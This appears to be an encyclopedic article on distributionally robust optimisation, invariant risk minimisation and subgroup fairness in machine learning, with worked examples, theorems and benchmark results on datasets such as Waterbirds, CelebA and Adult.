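# Worst-group and worst-case objectives in machine learning: distributionally robust optimisation, invariant risk minimisation and subgroup fairness

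## Average loss, groups and three fairness criteria

Worst-group and worst-case objectives are rules for training and judging machine learning models by their performance on the groups or conditions where they do worst, rather than by their average performance. A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that maps an input such as a photograph or a loan application to a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a set of examples with known answers. Two research fields arrived at worst-case objectives for different reasons. Researchers in robustness want a model to keep working when conditions change, for instance when a hospital uses a tumour detector developed on other hospitals' slides. Researchers in algorithmic fairness want a model that does not treat one sex or race unjustly. The two fields share much of their mathematics.

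### What an average can hide

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer (the label) and $\theta$ for the parameters. A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how bad the model's prediction for $x$ is when the right answer is $y$. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is the expected loss over a distribution $P$ of examples:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

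With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the error rate. Nobody observes $P$ itself, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples, a procedure with the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A group is a set of examples that share a recorded property. The property may be demographic, or it may combine a label with a circumstance, as in "photographs of cows on beaches". The group risk $R_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss within group $g$. If the groups do not overlap and group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of all examples, then

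$$R(\theta) = \sum_g p_g R_g(\theta)$$

so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on 95% of people and 60% accurate on the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1%. Someone who sees only that figure has no hint that the model is wrong about two in five members of the small group. If it were wrong about every one of them, the average would still be 93.1%. ERM also has a reason to make things worse: a change that gains half a percentage point on the large group and loses nine points on the small one raises the average slightly.

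Gaps of this size occur in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give an example in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets. A model that identifies land use from satellite images correctly classified 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, a region with far fewer images in the data.

### When conditions change

The small group's error matters even to someone who cares only about the average, because the groups' proportions may change. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Koh and colleagues separate two kinds. In a subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their shares change. If the 5% group above grows to half of all users, average accuracy drops from 96.1% to 79%, even though the model hasn't changed. In domain generalisation, the model is used under conditions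 that were absent from training, such as a new hospital or a new wildlife camera. A set of data collected under one set of conditions is usually called an environment, or domain.

Models are especially vulnerable to shift when they rely on a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but isn't expected to hold in use. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Keeping data from different environments separate helps expose the problem. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, but the shape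 of a cow does not. Pooling and shuffling the photographs, which is standard practice, destroys that information.

Whether a model can use such a correlation depends on its representation, the internal features $\Phi(x)$ that it computes from an input $x$. A classifier $w$ turns these features into a prediction $w(\Phi(x))$. If the representation kept the animal's shape but dropped the colour of the ground, $w$ could not use the spurious correlation.

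### Three fairness criteria

Fairness research usually begins with a sensitive attribute $A$, a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not lead a model to treat people unjustly. Each value of $A$ defines a group. Deleting the attribute from the data seldom prevents unjust treatment, because many other features correlate weakly with it and together predict it well. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that researchers have predicted gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy.

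The same chapter reduces dozens of proposed fairness criteria to three. Let $S$ be the model's score, which may be a probability or a yes or no, and let $Y$ be the true label. Each criterion must hold for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$ and for all values $s$ of $S$ and $y$ of $Y$.

Independence, also called demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

$$P(S = s \mid A = a) = P(S = s \mid A = b)$$

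Separation requires this only among people with the same true label. For yes-or-no decisions its common name is equalised odds, and it amounts to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

$$P(S = s \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(S = s \mid Y = y, A = b)$$

Sufficiency swaps the label and the score. Among people with the same score, the true label must be equally frequent in every group:

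$$P(Y = y \mid S = s, A = a) = P(Y = y \mid S = s, A = b)$$

A hypothetical lender illustrates how the three criteria differ. It receives loan applications from 100 people in each of two groups and approves the people it predicts will repay. Half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 would in fact repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
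| Would default, approved | 10 | 16 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 64 |

Separation holds because in both groups the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Independence fails because the lender approves 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. Sufficiency also fails, because 80% of approved applicants repay in group 1 (40 of 50) but only 50% do in group 2 (16 of 32).

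Independence suits cases where all groups have an equal claim to a good. But a company could satisfy it by hiring from two groups at the same rate while choosing carefully from one and carelessly from the other, and the poorly chosen hires would later look like evidence against their group. Separation draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, but it treats the recorded label as a measure of what people deserve, which is doubtful when the label reflects past injustice. Sufficiency lets a decision-maker interpret a score the same way for every group. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often approximately satisfies it without any intervention, provided the model can infer group membership from the features. Sufficiency therefore demands little of a developer, and a model can satisfy it while leaving existing practice largely unchanged.

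### Why the criteria conflict

Even a better lender generally could not meet all three criteria if the groups' true label rates differ. Let $p_a$ be the fraction of group $a$ with a positive label (its base rate), and take a yes-or-no classifier with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR.

If separation holds, both rates are the same in every group, and the share of group $a$ that receives a "yes" is

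$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p_a$$

This differs between groups whenever $p_a$ does, unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier is no better than a coin. So separation rules out independence. Separation also fixes the fraction of "yes" decisions that are correct, the positive predictive value:

$$\text{PPV}_a = \frac{\text{TPR}\,p_a}{\text{TPR}\,p_a + \text{FPR}\,(1-p_a)}$$

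For a classifier that produces both true and false positives, this rises with $p_a$, so sufficiency fails. Independence and sufficiency also cannot both hold when base rates differ. A group's base rate is the average, over its members' scores, of the proportion of people with each score who have a positive label. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, and each score corresponds to the same proportion of positive labels in both, their base rates must be equal.

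In the lending example, suppose the lender wants 80% of its approved applicants in group 2 to repay, as in group 1, while still approving 16 of the 20 who would repay. It can then approve only 4 who would default. The false positive rate in group 2 falls to 5%, compared with 20% in group 1, so separation no longer holds.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores that serve as probabilities. They required calibration within each group (of the people with score 0.7, 70% have a positive label) and equal average scores across groups, both among people with a positive label and among people with a negative one. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies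 however the scores are produced, so it covers human judges as well as software.

The result applies to a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended about equally often whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked. In ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a tool with equal predictive values must have at least one kind of error rate that differs between the groups.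 ProPublica was in effect testing for separation and Northpointe for part of sufficiency, and further measurement of the tool could not have settled which mattered more.

### Four recurring datasets

Most of the experimental evidence on these questions comes from a small number of datasets, and four of them appear again and again.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of waterbirds onto water and 95% of landbirds onto land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

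To build Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues labelled handwritten digits by whether they are below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured the images so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. The digit's shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time, which is less than colour does in training, so ERM relied on colour, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% in the test.

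*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that crowdworkers marked for toxicity and for any identities mentioned. The comments come from a pool of around 2 million from news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). The version in *WILDS* has 448,000 comments, and a model's score on it is its lowest true positive or true negative rate across mentions of eight identities, including female, Muslim, Black and LGBTQ.

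The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996 (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). The task is to use features such as age, sex and race to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

Two of the four datasets have defects that make their results less reliable. In Waterbirds, three species labelled "waterbird" are actually landbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that this known mistake distorts worst-group accuracies.

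More than 300 fairness papers had used the Adult dataset by 2021, but its income threshold of $50,000 causes problems. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that this was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that always answers "below" would therefore be right about nearly nine in ten women. A standard model is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women, so its error rate is higher for men than for women. The worst-off group in a dataset therefore need not be the disadvantaged group in society. The findings also depend on the threshold, as enforcing independence reduces accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000.

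### The maximum and the constraint

Objections to average loss lead to two different demands. One is to make the largest group risk as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; R_g(\theta)$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains against the worst mixture of known groups, takes this form. The other demand is that some quantity $D_g$ be the same in every group:

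$$\min_\theta \; R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_g(\theta) = D_{g'}(\theta) \;\text{ for all } g, g'$$

For independence, $D_g$ is the distribution of predictions in group $g$; for separation, it is that distribution conditional on the true label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also belongs to this family, but it uses environments instead of groups and requires the same classifier to be optimal in all of them.

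In the lending table, the lender is wrong about 20 applicants in each group, so the group risks are equal and the maximum risk is no higher than the average. Even so, its approval rates differ by 18 percentage points, and approved applicants in group 2 are far less likely to repay.

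## Training against the worst distribution

Minimising the largest group risk is one case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which is training that minimises the largest risk over a chosen set of distributions. It helps to picture a game. A learner picks the parameters $\theta$. An imagined adversary sees that choice and picks, from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of permitted distributions, the one on which the model does worst. The learner, expecting this, solves

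$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; R_Q(\theta)$$

where $R_Q(\theta)$ is the model's risk on the distribution $Q$ and "sup" stands for the highest risk the adversary can reach or approach. The name for $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set. If it contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice to make and DRO is just ERM. If it contains every distribution over the training examples, the adversary puts all the probability on the one example with the highest loss, and a single mislabelled photograph can decide the whole model. Useful uncertainty sets lie somewhere in between.

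### Reweighting single examples

Much of the literature uses a ball: all distributions within a fixed distance of the training distribution $P$. The distance is usually an $f$-divergence, which depends on the ratio $r$ between the new probability of an example and its old one:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \{\,Q : \mathbb{E}_P[f(r(x,y))] \le \rho\,\}, \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$ divergence, up to a constant factor. The ratio weights each example. The adversary can count one example three times and ignore another, as long as the weights average 1 and stay within the budget $\rho$. It cannot add examples that are not in the data.

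An adversary limited in this way puts more weight on the examples with the highest losses. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) showed that, for a wide family of divergences, the worst-case risk depends only on the losses above some threshold. Protecting against such shifts therefore means performing well on the hardest examples. With a $\chi^2$ ball, halving the gap to the best achievable worst-case risk takes about four times as much data, as is usual in statistics. But with the largest type of ball in their experiments, it takes about eight times as much, and they proved that no method can do substantially better in general. How to choose $f$ and $\rho$ remains an open problem, since hardly anyone knows how large a $\chi^2$ divergence to expect between, for example, this year's patients and next year's.

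Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that originated in finance, has a setting that is easier to interpret. Its uncertainty set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, so the adversary simply picks the share $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. Its value has a second formula, known as the dual:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; x, y) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

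where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Take ten examples with losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6, and let $\alpha = 0.2$. The worst fifth consists of the last two examples, with an average loss of 5. In the formula, $\eta = 4$ leaves an excess of 2 on one example out of ten, which gives $4 + 0.2/0.2 = 5$, and no other $\eta$ gives less.

The dual replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number, $\eta$, so a program can minimise over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives algorithms for CVaR and $\chi^2$ balls that need no more gradient evaluations when the training set or the model grows. The guarantees cover convex (bowl-shaped) losses. In tests on two image datasets, the algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that go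 through all the data at every step.

CVaR needs no group labels because the adversary finds the worst share, so it might protect groups that nobody has recorded. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) developed a convex procedure for this in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. Their models did well on unseen subpopulations when predicting lexical similarity, wine quality and recidivism.

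### When the ball returns the ordinary classifier

In classification, letting the adversary weight single examples can defeat the purpose of worst-case training. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 4% of examples and the adversary may choose any tenth of the data. The adversary picks all the errors and fills the rest of the tenth with correctly classified examples, which gives an error rate of 40%. For a classifier that is wrong about 6%, the rate is 60%. The error rate on the worst tenth is ten times the average error rate, up to a maximum of 100%, so ranking classifiers by their worst tenth produces the same order as ranking them by average error.

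Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for $f$-divergence balls in general, DRO and ERM with the 0-or-1 loss have the same best models as long as the worst-case risk stays below 1.

Real training replaces the 0-or-1 loss with a smooth substitute, because the error count has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues showed that, even with the most common substitutes, a model of unlimited flexibility trained with DRO on the full distribution can end up predicting each input's most probable label, as ERM would. For limited models and finite data, they showed that a DRO solution also solves, at least locally, an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, one that grows faster on bad mistakes. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers but does not, in general, make its error rate more robust. In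 regression, training and testing can use the same loss, so a steeper loss may improve robustness, though outliers remain a danger.

Hu and colleagues attributed the problem to an adversary that can set each example's weight independently. They proposed dividing the data into groups and letting the adversary change only the groups' shares. On the Adult income data, they grouped people by the true label and trained linear models. ERM and ball DRO had almost the same average error (15.3% and 15.4%) and the same error under the worst permitted change in the groups' shares (30.4%). The grouped version reduced the error under the worst change to 19.1% but raised average error to 18.7%. On another dataset, *satimage*, grouping raised average error from 25.2% to 32.2% and did not reduce the error under the worst shift.

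### Mixtures of known groups

Group DRO goes further in the same direction and removes the limit on how much the shares may change. If the training data are a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, the uncertainty set contains every other mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

The risk on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The adversary therefore maximises the risk by putting all the weight on the worst group, and the objective becomes $\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$.

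This set includes distributions much further from the training data than a small ball does, such as one in which a group that was 1% of the data becomes all of it. But the adversary can change only the proportions of the groups, so it can no longer put extra weight on just the examples the model gets wrong. This method requires someone to decide in advance which groups matter and label every training example by group, though the model doesn't need these labels once it is trained.

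### Two groups and one number

A small example makes the difference from ERM visible. Suppose a model must predict some quantity with a single number $\theta$, the same for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. Group A is 90% of the population, and the quantity has mean 0 and variance 1 there. In group B, the other 10%, it has mean 2 and variance 1. The group risks are

$$R_A(\theta) = \theta^2 + 1, \qquad R_B(\theta) = (\theta - 2)^2 + 1$$

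ERM minimises $0.9\,R_A + 0.1\,R_B$, which gives the population mean, $\theta = 0.2$. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two risks. $R_A$ rises and $R_B$ falls as $\theta$ moves from 0 to 2, so the larger risk is smallest where the two are equal, at $\theta = 1$.

| | $\theta$ | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.2 | 1.04 | 4.24 | 1.36 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

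Group B's risk falls by more than half, group A's nearly doubles, and the average rises from 1.36 to 2. The second row does not depend on the groups' sizes, so $\theta$ would still be 1 if B were one person in a thousand. Whether such a trade is right is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

CVaR connects the two rows. If the quantity is normally distributed in each group, a result of Duchi and Namkoong implies that the CVaR solution is 0.2 at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, even without group labels. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, however, CVaR does not measure group B's error. At $\theta = 0.2$, the worst tenth of the population has an average squared error of about 6.4, well above B's 4.24, and slightly more than half of that tenth are members of group A whose values lie far from their group's mean.

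### The weights behind the worst case

Ordinary training on different data could also have produced the group DRO solution. At $\theta = 1$, the slope of $R_A$ is $2\theta = 2$ and the slope of $R_B$ is $2(\theta - 2) = -2$. With weights of one half each, the slopes cancel, so $\theta = 1$ minimises $\tfrac12 R_A + \tfrac12 R_B$. ERM would have given the same solution if each member of B had counted nine times as much as each member of A.

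More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a minimiser of the worst-case risk over a finite set of environments is a stationary point (a point of zero slope) of some weighted sum of the environments' risks. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, showed that the risks need only be differentiable. They argue that if no weighted average of the groups' gradients is zero, then all the group risks fall in some direction. A small step in that direction also lowers the largest risk, so the starting point was not a minimum.

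Balancing the dataset is enough in the example only because the two groups are equally hard to predict. If the variance in B is 3, the risks cross at $\theta = 1.5$, where both are 3.25, and the weights that produce this solution are one quarter for A and three quarters for B. Equal weights would still give $\theta = 1$, with risks of 2 for A and 4 for B. The right weights depend on the solution, so finding them is as much work as solving the DRO problem.

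Now let the variance in B be 9. Its risk is then higher than A's at every reasonable $\theta$, and the adversary never looks at A. Group DRO chooses $\theta = 2$, which brings B's risk from 10 at $\theta = 1$ to 9, and pushes A's from 2 to 5. Słowik and Bottou warn of exactly this: a group with poor cameras or noisy records can dominate the maximum, so that small gains for it cost everyone else a great deal. Their remedy is to subtract a calibration constant $r_g$ from each group's risk:

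$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \big(R_g(\theta) - r_g\big)$$

A natural choice for $r_g$ is the lowest risk the model could reach on group $g$ if trained on that group alone. In the example this is 1 for A and 9 for B, and $\theta$ returns to 1, where each group's risk is 1 above its minimum. Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, therefore recommend first training on each group separately. If the best result for some group is still unacceptable, DRO cannot help, and the developer should look for better data or a better model.

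Conversely, Słowik and Bottou proved that any local minimum of any weighted average of group risks is also a local minimum of a calibrated DRO problem in which each calibration constant $r_g$ equals the group's risk at that point. The ERM solution $\theta = 0.2$ is therefore also a worst-case solution if the constants are set to 1.04 and 4.24, which means accepting those risks as the standard. Choosing the constants requires deciding which disparities are acceptable, and an algorithm can't make that decision.

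The equivalence with reweighting is complete when losses are convex, because every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and there it can fail. Słowik and Bottou give the pair

$$C_1(w) = \tanh(1+w) + \varepsilon w^2, \qquad C_2(w) = \tanh(1-w) + \varepsilon w^2$$

with $\varepsilon$ small and positive. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$. The equal-weight average does have zero slope there, but the point is a local maximum, so training on that average would move away from it. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two data points in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, and the minimiser under any choice of weights has a worst-case loss of 1.0. Infinite uncertainty sets need one more condition, which holds whenever all examples lie in a bounded range, as images do. Słowik and Bottou suspect that very large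 networks rarely meet the non-convex problem in practice, though they say the evidence for this is incomplete.

### The group DRO algorithm

Since nobody knows the right weights in advance, the usual algorithm learns them alongside the model. It keeps one weight $q_g$ per group, with the weights summing to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
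2. Raise the group's weight exponentially with the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient, in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of the steps. In the two-group example with variance 1 in both groups, start from the ERM solution $\theta = 0.2$ with weights of 0.5 each, and let both constants be 0.1. Suppose the first draw is from B and has the value 2. The loss is $1.8^2 = 3.24$, so B's weight rises to $0.5 \times e^{0.324} \approx 0.69$. After renormalisation B has 0.58 and A has 0.42. The gradient is $2(0.2 - 2) = -3.6$, and $\theta$ moves to $0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.58 \times 3.6 \approx 0.41$. As long as B's losses are higher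 on average, B's weight tends to keep growing and $\theta$ tends to keep moving towards B's mean. At $\theta = 1$ the two groups' expected losses are equal, and with equal weights their expected gradients cancel.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the algorithm, which switched to whichever group was currently worst, was unstable in some settings. They proved that the gradual update converges for convex losses of bounded size and slope. After $T$ steps, the expected worst-group risk of the averaged parameters exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the constant grows with the number of groups. The algorithm took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

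### Networks that fit every example

Most earlier work on DRO concerned models too small to fit their training data perfectly, whereas modern neural networks often can. Sagawa and colleagues ran the experiment that established group DRO for such networks, although their first result was disappointing. Besides Waterbirds, they used two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions, so the difficult groups are the pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction. The models were ResNet50, a standard image network, and BERT, a language model, both already trained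 on other data.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, on test data.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

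Under standard settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. Both group DRO and ERM reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group. When the loss on every training example is close to zero, so is the average loss of the worst group. The ERM model is therefore already nearly optimal for the worst-case objective, and the adversary has almost no loss to upweight. The failure appears only on new examples, because a network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise others. This account does not fully explain the 17-point gain on Waterbirds, since two models can both fit the training data and still differ depending on how training reached them.

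Sagawa and colleagues then regularised the networks to keep them from fitting every training example. They either added a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large parameters, with $\lambda$ at 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA instead of the usual 0.0001, or stopped training early, after a single pass through the images. A regularised network gets some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularised networks also perform more similarly on training and test data, so most of that difference carried over to the test set. Group DRO's average accuracy was never more than three percentage points below ERM's. The penalty did not help BERT, for which only early stopping worked.

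Some of the contrast in the table comes from ERM getting worse, since regularisation cut its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 6.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, in which each method uses the settings that suit it best. They included a third method, upweighting, which samples equally often from every group but keeps the weights fixed.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
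|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Group DRO still clearly outperforms ERM. On the two image datasets, however, simple balancing achieved most of the improvement, as the theory of reweighting would suggest. On MultiNLI, some groups are easier to fit than others, as in the example with unequal variances, and fixed equal weights overcorrected. In later benchmarks that repeat this comparison, the more elaborate methods perform less favourably.

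A further adjustment accounts for part of the Waterbirds and CelebA figures in the second table. Small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This term is a calibration constant with the opposite sign, and it makes training aim for a lower loss in smaller groups, where the gap is likely to be larger. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy by about three points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one point.

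The researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data, which for Waterbirds they had made more balanced than the training set. Real validation data would usually contain as few rare cases as the training data, which would make the choice much noisier. The groups need not be perfect, however. When the researchers replaced the sex label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, for 64 groups in all, accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

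### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO lets the groups' shares change but assumes each group's own distribution is fixed, which is risky for a group with 56 training examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* relaxes this assumption with a two-level uncertainty set. The adversary still chooses the groups' shares, but it can also change the distribution within each group, up to a radius of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The radius is therefore larger for smaller groups.

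For this inner level, the method uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. This permits examples that nobody has collected, whereas an $f$-divergence could only reweight the same 56 birds. Distances between pixels mean little, so the method moves examples in the space of the network's last internal features and keeps their labels fixed. After drawing an example, the algorithm takes one additional step, in which it shifts the features in the direction that increases the loss and, if they have left the permitted radius, brings them back to its edge. It then continues the four steps of group DRO with the altered features. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the method is the same as group DRO.

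The researchers tested it by changing the rarest group between training and test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in the test. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the rarest group's test images by 90 degrees. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

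| | Group DRO | Two-level set |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Colored MNIST, shifted | 65.9 | 71.8 |

Group DRO's accuracy on CelebA fell by almost 30 points under a shift involving glasses, and three other methods that use group labels did about as badly, at 50% to 61%. The two-level set recovered less than half of the loss. Its lead on Colored MNIST is uncertain, because group DRO's results there varied by about eight points between runs. On the original versions of all three datasets, the two methods were within about a point of each other. The same team designed both the shifts and the method, so the CelebA result is stronger evidence that group DRO is vulnerable to shifts within a group than that the two-level set will work on unplanned shifts.

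## Judging a model by its worst-off group

A company that expects its mix of users to change has a practical reason to use group DRO. Under minimax group fairness, the same objective is a requirement of justice. The highest group risk should be as low as possible, even if the groups' shares never change and the average risk rises. The main alternative is the more familiar requirement that all groups have equal error rates.

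### The lowest maximum or equal errors

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) treats each group's risk as a separate objective. One model dominates another if it gives no group a higher risk and at least one group a lower one. A model is Pareto optimal if no available model dominates it, and a minimax Pareto fair model has the lowest worst-group risk among the Pareto-optimal ones. The restriction matters when models tie on worst-group risk. Suppose every available model is wrong about 30% of group B, but one is wrong about 5% of group A and another about 30%. The two tie under the plain minimax standard, but the Pareto condition excludes the second because it makes more errors on A and no fewer on B.

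Groups' interests do not always conflict. For two standard losses and a model of unlimited flexibility, Martinez and colleagues proved that a group's risk is the sum of two parts: a floor, which is the lowest risk any model can achieve for that group with the given features, and a penalty for departing from the group's own best predictions. If the features relate to the label in the same way in every group, or if they reveal each person's group, one model can reach every floor. Otherwise, at least one group's risk stays above its floor. Using a separate model for each group would avoid the problem, but the law may not allow it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lending decisions based on race or sex, and it is commonly read as ruling out separate models too, as Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025).

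Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, describe the standard as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator raises the weights of groups with high errors, as in the group DRO algorithm, but the learner trains a complete model in every round instead of taking one small step. The final predictor picks one of these models at random each time it is used. With $K$ groups, $\ln K / (2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds bring the worst group's error to within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, or about 460 rounds for ten groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round, which is realistic for least-squares regression but not for most classification, where Diana and colleagues had to use heuristics. Their method also allows groups to overlap.

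They also offer a relaxed version that minimises the average error while keeping every group's error at or below a cap $\gamma$. In the original two-group example, minimax gives both groups a risk of 2. Raising the cap to 2.5 allows $\theta \approx 0.78$, with risks of 1.60 for A and 2.50 for B, and lowers the average from 2 to 1.69.

An equal-error rule limits the difference between groups instead. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) gives a maximum difference in accuracy as an example. Martinez and colleagues proved that a model with equal group risks is never better for any group than the minimax Pareto fair model. Otherwise, the common risk would be below the minimax model's highest risk, and that model would not be minimax. With two groups, the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest risk gap is also the minimax one, but with three or more groups the two can differ.

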